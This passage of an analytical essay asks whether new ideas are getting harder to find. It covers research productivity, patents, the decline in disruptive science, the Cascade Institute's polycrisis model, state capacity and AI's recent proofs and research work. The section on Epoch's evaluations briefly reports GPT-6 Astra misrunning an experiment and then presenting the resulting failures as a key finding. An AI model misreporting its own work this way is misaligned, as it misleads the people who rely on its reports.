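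The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom) emphasizes training instead. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Young researchers can study for longer, which delays their first discoveries, or specialize more narrowly, which means they need a team for problems that cross specialties. Either way, each of them can do less alone. In an earlier version (2005), Jones tested six predictions of the theory on data about individual inventors and found evidence for all of them. Inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams.

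The burden of knowledge is a concrete version of Homer-Dixon's point about the limits of the human mind. The burden need not always grow, because a good theory can replace many facts and a new technology can make old skills unnecessary. We also cannot tell from Jones's evidence on training and teams how much of the fall in research productivity the burden explains.

Some other proposed causes have nothing to do with how hard ideas are to find. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an online essay, compares research to a car that burns more fuel for the same distance. The car may be climbing a hill, but its engine may also be wearing out. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may do research mainly to defend their market position, and that the decline in public research as a share of the economy may have contributed. *Below the Surface* (2026) also blames how research projects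 are chosen, since new ideas can be overlooked.

Changes in who becomes a researcher may also have contributed to the decline. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) model this in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. When the field expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it, which temporarily lowers average productivity. Bloom and colleagues think their method already allows for this, because less able researchers earn less and so count for less. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, the allowance is too small, and extending the past decline into the future overstates how hard research will become.

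### Patents and the growth they bring

People who expect innovation to solve climate and resource problems usually assume that it will remain as productive as in the recent past. *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter, 2010) uses US patent records to test that assumption. A companion chapter, *Productivity of Invention* (Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky), concludes that this optimism "may be unwarranted."

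Newer work on patents is more encouraging. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth instead of observing them directly, so anything that keeps a good idea from reaching the market looks like a failure to have one. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of a better seed that farmers do not buy. Yields stay flat, so the plant breeders appear unproductive. In Homer-Dixon's terms, the idea was generated but not delivered.

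Fort and colleagues linked US patents to census records of companies from 1977 onward and studied the two steps separately. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the mid-2010s. A 10% increase in a company's research spending was followed by about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more at the end of the period. The sample matters a great deal, because patents per dollar fell among publicly traded companies, which many earlier studies relied on and which account for a shrinking share of patents.

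Because companies might be patenting trivial things, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, then dropped sharply, but still ended above where they began. Growth in a company's stock of patents also remained a good predictor of growth in its sales per worker. The part of sales-per-worker growth that patents did not predict declined after the early 2000s.

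These results can be reconciled with those of Bloom and colleagues, who measure percentage gains. Suppose a company with 100 patents adds 10 in a year, and later, when it has 400, doubles its research budget and adds 20. It gets as many patents per dollar as before, but its stock grows by 5% instead of 10%, at twice the cost. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that a larger flow of patents need not mean faster growth in the stock. But they also report that the national stock of patents grew faster over the period, which is hard to explain if ideas were steadily running out.

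Patents are a weak measure of new ideas. Companies keep many ideas secret instead of patenting them, and those ideas may have become harder to find. Growth in patents also predicts only about a quarter of the sales growth of patenting companies over four decades. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways to measure research productivity and notes that they do not rise and fall together, so it is unwise to rely heavily on any one of them.

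If ideas are still plentiful, something else is holding growth back. Asterisk cites research showing that less productive American companies have gained market share from more productive ones, and that companies behind the leaders in their industries catch up less often. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may spread less easily between companies. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, which uses data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) argue instead that companies' research has become more effective, but so has their competitors' research, and each company's innovations become obsolete sooner. If so, the benefits of a faster supply of ideas would be partly offset because companies would replace each other's products more quickly.

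### Whether science is becoming less disruptive

A separate dispute is about the kind of ideas researchers produce. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents have become less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. A disruptive discovery makes earlier work obsolete, while a consolidating one builds on it. If disruptive discoveries became rarer, Jones's burden of knowledge would get heavier, because researchers could discard less earlier work.

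*The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), the preprint of the *Nature* article, uses the CD index, which depends on what later authors cite. In its simplest form, it is

(*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) ÷ (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ),

where *n*ᵢ later papers cite the original paper but none of its references, *n*ⱼ cite both, and *n*ₖ cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the original, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. The highest possible score is 1, when everyone who cites the paper ignores its predecessors. Authors now cite more papers than they used to, which can lower scores by raising *n*ₖ. Park, Leahey and Funk adjusted for this and still found a decline.

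*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) identifies a more serious problem. When a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing its predecessors, so *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once it is cited. Such records make up a shrinking share of the data over time, so the average score falls even if science does not change. Without them, the decline almost disappears for papers and becomes notably smaller for patents.

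Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that their critics' own data and statistical model still show a significant decline, as large as the difference between an average paper and a Nobel Prize winner's. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 studies of the question and reports that most found a decline. But three of its five authors also wrote the disputed paper, and many of the studies use the same few databases, so they may share the same missing references.

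Studies that do not use citations are more persuasive. One analysis of the wording of US patents found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines among car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints. However, the earliest items in any collection may look original partly because the collection contains nothing older. Wu and colleagues also list exceptions, including AI research after 2014 and highly disruptive patents after 2008. *Below the Surface* notes that researchers still dispute how large the decline is and whether the index is valid.

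Even if the average disruptiveness of papers has really declined, the number of breakthroughs may not have. A study of 41 million papers found that the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Most of the growth was in work that consolidates existing ideas. The extra researchers therefore produced little additional disruptive work, but the supply of new ideas did not shrink.

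### Total progress and social ideas

In medicine, too, progress continued while research productivity fell. After 1950, life expectancy in the United States rose by about 1.8 years per decade, with no sign of slowing in the data that Bloom and colleagues used, even though each clinical trial achieved less. Patients benefit from the total progress, regardless of how much each researcher contributes. None of these studies measures how much ingenuity is needed, so they cannot show that a gap is opening.

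These measures also cover almost nothing except technical ingenuity. Patents, crop yields and transistor counts cannot show whether people are getting better or worse at designing tax systems, settling disputes over rivers or running hospitals. Homer-Dixon considers such ideas more important than technical ones, and fixing the possible problems in American markets, such as weak competition, would also require them. The inventory does include a study that found a decline in the disruptiveness of legal cases. But judges have a duty to follow precedent, and a ruling that settles a question for fifty years may do more good than one that overturns an earlier ruling.

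## Whether governments are falling behind their problems

Patents and crop yields do not show whether governments are keeping up with their problems. Governments could fall behind because problems are getting harder, because governments are getting worse at carrying out solutions, or both. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes the first possibility. It lists stresses such as climate change, debt, forced migration and political extremism, and says they "appear to be overwhelming our societies' problem-solving and adaptive capacities."

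### How crises feed one another

Homer-Dixon and his colleagues at the Cascade Institute, the Canadian research center he founded, call the present situation a polycrisis, meaning a set of crises that worsen one another. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word more than two decades ago, and it became fashionable at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023. In a talk for the Canada School of Public Service's *Governing in a Complex World Series* (2024), Homer-Dixon said he wished for a different term.

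In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) say a global polycrisis occurs when crises in several worldwide systems affect one another and leave humanity much worse off. The combined harm must be different from, and is usually greater than, the harm the crises would cause separately. Unrelated disasters that occur in the same year do not count.

Their explanation starts with a single crisis, which needs both a stress and a trigger. Stresses build up over years or decades and make a system less stable, like a ball in a basin that keeps getting shallower. A trigger is a sudden event that knocks the ball out. Before 2008, banks bought opaque securities based on overvalued housing and came to depend heavily on one another. The failure of Lehman Brothers then set off a cascade of defaults, which ended only when central banks rescued major banks and sharply cut interest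 rates. Triggers are hard to predict, but stresses are easier to see coming, so governments have some chance of acting on them before a crisis.

Lawrence and colleagues describe three main ways in which crises in different systems become entangled:

1. Common stresses. An aging population needs more health care and also leaves fewer workers to pay for it.
2. Domino effects. The Covid-19 pandemic increased inequality, and heavy government spending in response set off inflation.
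3. Feedback loops. Economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders win power. They cut ties with the world economy, which makes the turmoil worse, and they then gain support by blaming foreigners for it.

If this is right, the need for ingenuity can grow faster than the number of problems. A government may be unable to end one crisis until it has ended a second, which depends on ending the first. Trial and error also becomes less useful, because a harmful practice can bring benefits until a system passes a threshold, after which the damage may be irreversible. When a risk spans several ministries or countries, each can leave it to the others.

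Lawrence and colleagues argue that the world is in a worsening polycrisis. They point out that air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, that container traffic has more than tripled since 2000, and that outbreaks of diseases from animals have become more frequent and severe. Dense connections let trouble spread quickly, but they also let countries send each other grain, money and scientific findings, so growing traffic does not by itself show that the world has become harder to govern. Lawrence and colleagues admit that it "remains unclear" exactly how today's crises are connected.

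They also count the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09 as possible earlier polycrises, which gives some support to critics who see nothing new in the present one. Other critics think the term distracts from the capitalist interests they hold responsible. *The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space* argues that Lawrence and colleagues underestimate both politics and deep uncertainty.

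Their definition also makes it hard to tell how well governments are doing. It requires a crisis to cause actual harm, so it excludes the Cuban Missile Crisis, which threatened a nuclear war that never happened. Anyone who counts crises this way will miss the ones that governments prevented.

### A model of the whole world

The Cascade Institute built its Polycrisis Core Model to work out where these interactions could lead. The model divides the world into 11 systems, such as the economy, health, energy and world order, and gives each system three to five possible states. Health, for example, can have a low, medium or high burden of disease. A scenario combines one state from each system, which makes 4.05 million possible scenarios.

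Homer-Dixon (2026) explains the method, cross-impact balance analysis, in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*. The team made 1,832 judgments about how each state of one system would affect each state of every other system in 2040. They gave a score of +3 if they were highly confident that one state would promote the other, and −3 if they were highly confident that it would inhibit it. For instance, they gave widespread state failure a +3 for promoting a fragmented world order.

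Software then adds up the scores for each state in a given scenario. If every system is in its highest-scoring state, the scenario is stable, and the team calls it an attractor. Otherwise the software changes the system whose current state scores furthest below its highest-scoring one and adds up the scores again, repeating this until it reaches an attractor.

Homer-Dixon illustrates the method with a small matrix of three unnamed systems. Suppose that they are government, the economy and energy, and that the world starts with a weak government, a growing economy and clean energy. His scores then give these totals:

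| System | Starting state | Totals at the start | Totals once government is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Weak | Capable 3, weak −3 | Capable 3, weak −3 |
| Economy | Growing | Growing 1, shrinking −1 | Growing 3, shrinking −3 |
| Energy | Clean | Fossil 2, mixed −2, clean 0 | Fossil 1, mixed −3, clean 2 |

At the start, two systems are in states that score lower than their alternatives. Capable government scores 6 points higher than weak government, and fossil energy scores 2 points higher than clean energy, so the software changes the government first. Capable government then raises clean energy's score above fossil energy's, and the scenario is stable.

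The same matrix has a second attractor, which combines weak government, a growing economy and fossil energy. The software would have ended up there if it had changed energy first. If it had changed both systems at once, it would have reached a capable government with fossil energy, which is also unstable, and then alternated forever between that state and the starting one. Where a scenario ends up can therefore depend on the rule for making changes as well as on what the experts believe.

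The full model in *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) has 10 attractors, and most of the likely futures are bad. If people do not intervene, today's world moves to an attractor called Deterioration, as do about 1.8 million other scenarios. In the April 2026 version, the good attractor, called Hope, included breakthroughs in farming and clean energy, but also strong democracy, low violence and low inequality. The planet still warmed by 2.5 to 4°C.

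The results have changed considerably from one version to the next.

| Version | Attractors | Scenarios that lead to Hope | Scenarios that lead to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 11 | About 10,000 | About 540,000 |
| April 2026 | 11 | About 52,000 | About 688,000 |
| August 2026 | 10 | About 67,000 | About 677,000 |

The number of scenarios that lead to Hope grew fivefold between the first two versions. The 2025 results came from changing every inconsistent system at once, whereas the April 2026 version changes one at a time and forbids jumps that the team considers impossible. The new rule may account for much of the increase, and Homer-Dixon calls the choice of rule "critically important."

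### What the model can show

Of the 4.05 million scenarios, 67,000 (1.7%) lead to the Hope attractor. The share of scenarios that lead to an attractor is not its probability, because the model counts every scenario once, however implausible, including those that combine a war between great powers with strong global governance.

The Cascade Institute has been inconsistent about how much the model can do. Homer-Dixon (2025) writes in *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5* that it "predicts" the future states of the global system. The institute's project page, *Polycrisis Core Model*, describes a tool for exploring "plausible futures," a claim that is easier to defend.

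The scores are also a problem. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the Cascade Institute's short guide to the method, defines a score as the degree to which one state promotes or inhibits another, but the team scored how confident it was that an effect exists. The software adds these scores as if they measured strength, so a weak effect that everyone is sure of can outweigh a powerful one that the experts doubt. A zero can mean that there is no effect, that opposing effects cancel out, or that nobody knows.

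Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their values influence their judgments and that no team can reflect every worldview. They hope their errors will mostly cancel out. That would be reasonable if the errors were independent, but a small group of colleagues who have worked together for years probably share some of them. The team is testing the model for bias and plans to publish its reasons for each score so that other people can substitute their own judgments.

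One such check used Anthropic's Claude. The team taught it how the model works and asked it to produce its own scores. Claude gave the same score as the team in 40% of cases and came within one point in 86%. Its scores produced six attractors, five of them bad and one nearly identical to Hope. This suggests that Hope does not depend on one team's peculiar opinions. But the test was not independent, because Claude learned the model from that team and was presumably trained on much of the same research. The small differences in scores also changed the number of attractors from ten to six.

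The model is most useful for working out what a set of beliefs implies. Someone who believes that inequality weakens democracy, that weak democracies manage technology badly, and a thousand other such links cannot work out in their head which combinations would last. The April version also includes a scenario that leads to Hope and is only four steps from the present, though a single step can be as large as upgrading the whole world's transportation from "fit for now" to "fit for the future".

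The model is weak evidence that governments are losing ground. It gives each system a single state for the entire world, so it cannot represent a future in which some governments cope well and others fail. It also has no measure of how much ingenuity the world needs or produces. The deterioration it forecasts comes from the team's existing beliefs about how the world's systems affect one another.

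### Whether crises also prompt solutions

Some critics of the polycrisis idea reply that crises lead people to innovate and cooperate, and that one solution can relieve several problems. During the Little Ice Age, when colder and icier seas disrupted shipping, the Danish government supported experiments in seafaring and canal building, and trade prospered. In China, the Ming and Qing dynasties kept a network of public granaries to relieve the frequent famines of the same period. The granaries needed hardly any new technology, but they did require social ingenuity, because officials had to fill them in good years and distribute the grain fairly in bad ones.

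Long-run trends in human welfare also count against the idea that problems are overwhelming the world. A much smaller share of people live in extreme poverty than in 1990. Natural disasters kill far fewer people than they did a century ago, even though the population is about four times as large. Storms and droughts still occur, so people must have become better at forecasting them, building for them and feeding the survivors. On these two measures, the supply of ingenuity has grown faster than the need for it.

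Past success does not guarantee future success. If Lawrence and colleagues are right about thresholds, living standards could keep improving until shortly before a breakdown. Solutions can also create new risks. Desalination turned Israel from a country short of water into an exporter, but Israel and its neighbors would now run short if the plants failed. Japan's sea walls limit tsunami damage, but they can trap water when rivers flood.

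Wealth is not a reliable measure of preparedness either. During the Covid-19 pandemic, excess death rates were higher in the United States, Russia and Brazil than in many industrializing countries. The falls in poverty and disaster deaths show that governments are not failing at everything, but not that they are ready for problems they have not yet faced.

### Whether states have become less capable

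Even if problems are getting harder, governments might be getting better at dealing with them. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, so it concerns delivering ingenuity rather than generating ideas. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) measures it for the basic functions of a modern state: defending the country, keeping order, collecting revenue, and providing the administration and infrastructure that an economy needs.

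Nobody can observe state capacity directly, so Hanson and Sigman infer it from 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015. Some are expert ratings, such as the quality of the bureaucracy. Others are facts about what governments do, such as how often they take a census. A government that relies on income tax gets a higher score than one that relies on tariffs, because income tax is harder to collect. In the version of the model they adopted, each indicator depends on capacity as follows:

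*x*ₖ = *c*ₖ + *λ*ₖ*y* + *ε*ₖ,

where *x*ₖ is a country's value on indicator *k* in a given year, *y* is its capacity in that year, *λ*ₖ is how strongly the indicator reflects capacity, *c*ₖ is a constant and *ε*ₖ is error. The method looks for the values of *y* that best account for all the indicators together. Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate separate scores for taxation, coercion and administration, but the data could not distinguish them. States that are good at one tend to be good at the others.

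The measure of government capacity excludes, by design, results such as school enrollment and infant mortality, because they would confuse what a government can do with what it chooses to do. For example, a country may have few children in school because its government cannot run schools or because it has chosen to spend the money on something else.

Hanson and Sigman checked the measure against an experiment in which researchers mailed 10 letters to nonexistent addresses in each of 159 countries to see whether the post office would return them. Returning a letter doesn't take brilliance, but it does require postal workers to follow a procedure unsupervised. About 60% of the letters came back. After adjusting for national income, countries that scored one point higher on the roughly five-point capacity scale returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters and took about 69 fewer days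 to do so.

State capacity rose in most countries between 1975 and 2015. It rose most in Uganda, Bolivia, Rwanda, Lesotho and Nicaragua, and fell most in Somalia, Libya, Venezuela, Syria, Kuwait and Iraq, several of which had been through wars. This is good evidence against a general decline in governments' ability to do their basic work. The longer history is also evidence against such a decline, at least in Europe. *The Rise of Effective States in Europe* (Dincecco, 2015) attributes the development of capable states there to political innovations, which Homer-Dixon would call social ingenuity.

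However, a government can become more capable and still fall behind if its problems grow faster than its capacity. Hanson and Sigman measure only capacity, so their data cannot show whether this is happening. The data also end before the pandemic. Most of their indicators concern things that rich countries learned to do long ago, such as taking a reliable census and collecting income tax, and a state that does these things can still take twenty years to build a railway.

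### Why capable states can be slow

Mancur Olson's argument about narrow interest groups, which is part of Homer-Dixon's account of social friction, is one explanation for such delays. A subsidy may cost each taxpayer a dollar and bring a few companies millions, so the companies lobby for it and the taxpayers hardly notice. Olson thought such interest groups accumulate in societies that stay stable for a long time. If so, the countries with the most capable officials may also have the most lobbies obstructing them.

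Procedures also accumulate. A legislature may require an extra audit after a scandal, or an extra study after a badly planned road. Each rule solves a real problem, but officials have to follow all of them, and nobody gains much by removing one. Tainter's theory of complexity predicts this pattern, since the first few safeguards prevent the worst abuses and later ones add less.

The third explanation is that too many people can say no. Suppose a power line needs ten separate approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each one. If the decisions are independent, its chance of getting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Cutting the number of approvals to five would raise the chance to 59%, and halving each agency's refusal rate would have about the same effect. If each approval takes six months and they must come one after another, even a project that gets all ten waits five years.

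These explanations suggest different remedies. Hiring better engineers would help an agency that designs bad power lines, but not one that designs good ones and then waits for permission to build them. The 2025 debate over "abundance" in the United States was largely about this. Supporters blamed accumulated rules and reviews for shortages of housing and clean energy. Some opponents thought concentrated corporate power mattered more, or worried about losing protections for the environment and for people living near construction sites. The opponents have a point that some projects deserve to fail. A review that stops a bad dam is useful, even though it looks like delay in any count of what gets built.

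### Three kinds of failure

A government may leave a problem unsolved because it does not know what to do, because it knows but is unable to do it, or because it is able but unwilling. New ideas directly address only the first cause, though people often call all three a lack of solutions. Climate policy has examples of each.

| Failure | Example in climate policy | What might help |
|---|---|---|
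| Not knowing what to do | Nobody has found an affordable way to make some product without fossil fuels | Research |
| Knowing but being unable | A government wants to extend its power grid but lacks the money or trained staff | Revenue, training, simpler procedures |
| Knowing but being unwilling | A government could tax carbon but fears losing voters or donors | Compensation for the losers, political pressure |

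O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, put climate change almost entirely in the third category. They argue that the world already has the technologies it needs and that renewable energy is cheaper than fossil fuels. They see the obstacles as economic structures, misinformation and vested interests. "The issue isn't knowledge, it's action," they write. They accept that AI may offer new solutions but see no guarantee that people will use them.

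O'Neill and colleagues are probably right about much of the electricity supply, but their claim is too sweeping. Lawrence and colleagues note that fossil fuels still power nearly all long-distance transportation and remain essential for making steel, cement, plastic and fertilizer. Substitutes may exist for some of these uses, but if they cost much more than fossil fuels, a cheaper one would be a real advance. O'Neill and colleagues also say little about governments that are willing to act but unable to. A poor country with a weak tax system may want solar power and be unable to finance it.

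A more basic reply is that technology can change what governments are willing to do. Suppose that replacing a coal plant with solar power and batteries costs a country an extra $20 million and prevents $50 million of climate damage, only $5 million of it in that country. The world gains $30 million, but the country loses $15 million, so it waits for others to act first. If solar power and batteries then become $3 million cheaper than coal, the country gains $8 million by switching, even without a treaty. Companies that install solar panels also start to lobby for more of them.

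O'Neill and colleagues themselves say that renewables are now cheaper than fossil fuels, which is the main premise of this reply. Engineers and manufacturers made them cheaper, and this reduced the amount of cooperation that climate policy needs. That supports Hassabis's hope that technical ingenuity can make up for some of the missing social ingenuity, but it doesn't show that the technology had to come from advanced AI.

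Lower prices do not remove every political obstacle. Coal companies and miners still lose when a plant closes, and they can lobby against it. A coal plant that has already paid for itself may be cheaper to keep running than a solar farm is to build. O'Neill and colleagues also warn of a rebound effect, in which people respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more. Cheap solar power could then add to the energy supply without replacing much coal. To prevent this, they propose legal caps on energy and material use. But the caps would threaten the same vested interests that O'Neill and colleagues blame for the lack of climate action, so this remedy depends on overcoming the unwillingness to act that they describe.

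Ignorance and unwillingness are also harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. Miners may oppose closing a coal plant because nobody has offered them a credible way to make a living afterward. A compensation plan that the miners trusted and taxpayers would accept might make the government willing to act. Homer-Dixon would call such a plan social ingenuity, and the lack of one a shortage of ideas. But a better plan will not persuade the plant's owners if they simply want to keep their profits and have enough influence to do so.

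## What AI adds to the supply of ideas

New ideas help most with problems that persist because nobody knows how to solve them. By December 2026, AI had answered several technical questions, mostly in mathematics and computer science, that specialists had worked on for decades. Even a famous proof may add nothing to a society's supply of ingenuity until people find a use for it. A routine check on widely used software can add to that supply immediately.

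### Proofs, algorithms and verified software

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had tried for about 90 years to find out whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite.

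OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company put groups of AI agents to work on several famous problems, using a model it was still training. It asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and used the company's coding tool to pass useful insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

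People therefore chose the problem and decided when to concentrate on it, while the agents found the proof. Credit is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were already using AI to extend an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his and Alpöge's work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force.

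OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the text the agents produced on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. The text on Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that. This is cheap for an answer that mathematicians had sought for 90 years, but few university departments could afford it.

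On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of calculation open since the late 1970s. It concerns two formulas for a square grid of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 10-by-10 grid, each formula has more than 3.6 million terms. The minus signs in the determinant make a shortcut possible, so a computer needs only about *n*³ steps for an *n*-by-*n* grid. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the most important result of the year in his field "for now".

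The same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. A company laying cable between towns faces this problem. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI," and that they verified, simplified and clarified them. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades, but it will make little difference to cable companies because existing methods were already almost as fast.

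Software verification has more immediate practical benefits. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything in its specification, while one of Claude's proofs shows only that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. But people already use these libraries, so the proofs can help as soon as they are finished.

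### Why these problems suit AI

In all these cases, a computer or an expert can check an answer much more easily than anyone can find one, and little is lost when an attempt fails. Suppose each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and more than 99% for 5,000.

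Among 5,000 attempts, about five will be right, and a proof checker will reject all the others. A human judge who accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones would accept about 50 wrong answers and five right ones, so only one accepted answer in eleven would be correct. Generating many attempts is therefore much less useful when the checking is even slightly unreliable. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not really independent. OpenAI's staff dealt with this partly by encouraging different groups of agents to try different approaches.

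Checkable answers also make AI easier to train, because developers can automatically reward correct ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. A checker cannot choose the problem. Lean can confirm that a proof about a software library is valid, but people have to decide whether the proof rules out the failures they care about.

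### Work that is harder to check

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the two best models met an average of 65% of the requirements. Their work still needed corrections before it could be used. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

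*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. The last weakness is especially serious because a model that cannot recognize the best answer gains little from producing thousands of answers.

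The test is also biased against the models. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task after a model could do it acceptably most of the time, and now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, models will always seem to fail at the remaining ones. 82% is also a large improvement on October's best score, if the two rounds are comparable.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a similar contrast. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

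METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These weaknesses may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks.

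The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by more than a factor of two in either direction.

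Records of everyday work suggest much shorter horizons. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the forecast lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's records and 41 times those in Google's. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

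Company records may also include tasks that nobody could have completed, and researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve. Naam also compares the records with extrapolations from benchmark scores, which are less reliable than METR's direct measurements. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Everyday research involves vague instructions and unstated standards, which tests with checkable answers mostly leave out.

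### Ordinary science

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists collectively studied shrank by about 5%, as AI drew them toward fields with plenty of data.

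The threefold difference probably overstates what AI does for a scientist, because productive and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first. Most of the papers also predate today's agents. The narrowing is small compared with the apparent gain in output, but it could matter if the problems a society most needs to solve are in fields with little data. A poor country trying to restore eroded soil, for example, may have few measurements to give a model.

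Ideas from AI are put to use fastest when the organization that finds them can also test and apply them. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes changes to a program and keeps the best ones, had found a better rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Google could test it in simulations and then install it in its own data centers. A new drug or battery material needs laboratory work first, and a drug then needs trials and approval.

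### What a larger research workforce would do

If AI can do research, it adds to the number of researchers, so the model that Bloom and colleagues favor, growth = *αA*^(−*β*) × *S*, gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that AI makes the research workforce ten times as large overnight, that it then stays the same size, and that AI researchers are as good as human ones. If *β*, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, is the same as in the earlier example, the results are:

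| Year | Growth with ten times as many researchers | Growth with the original number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 17 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

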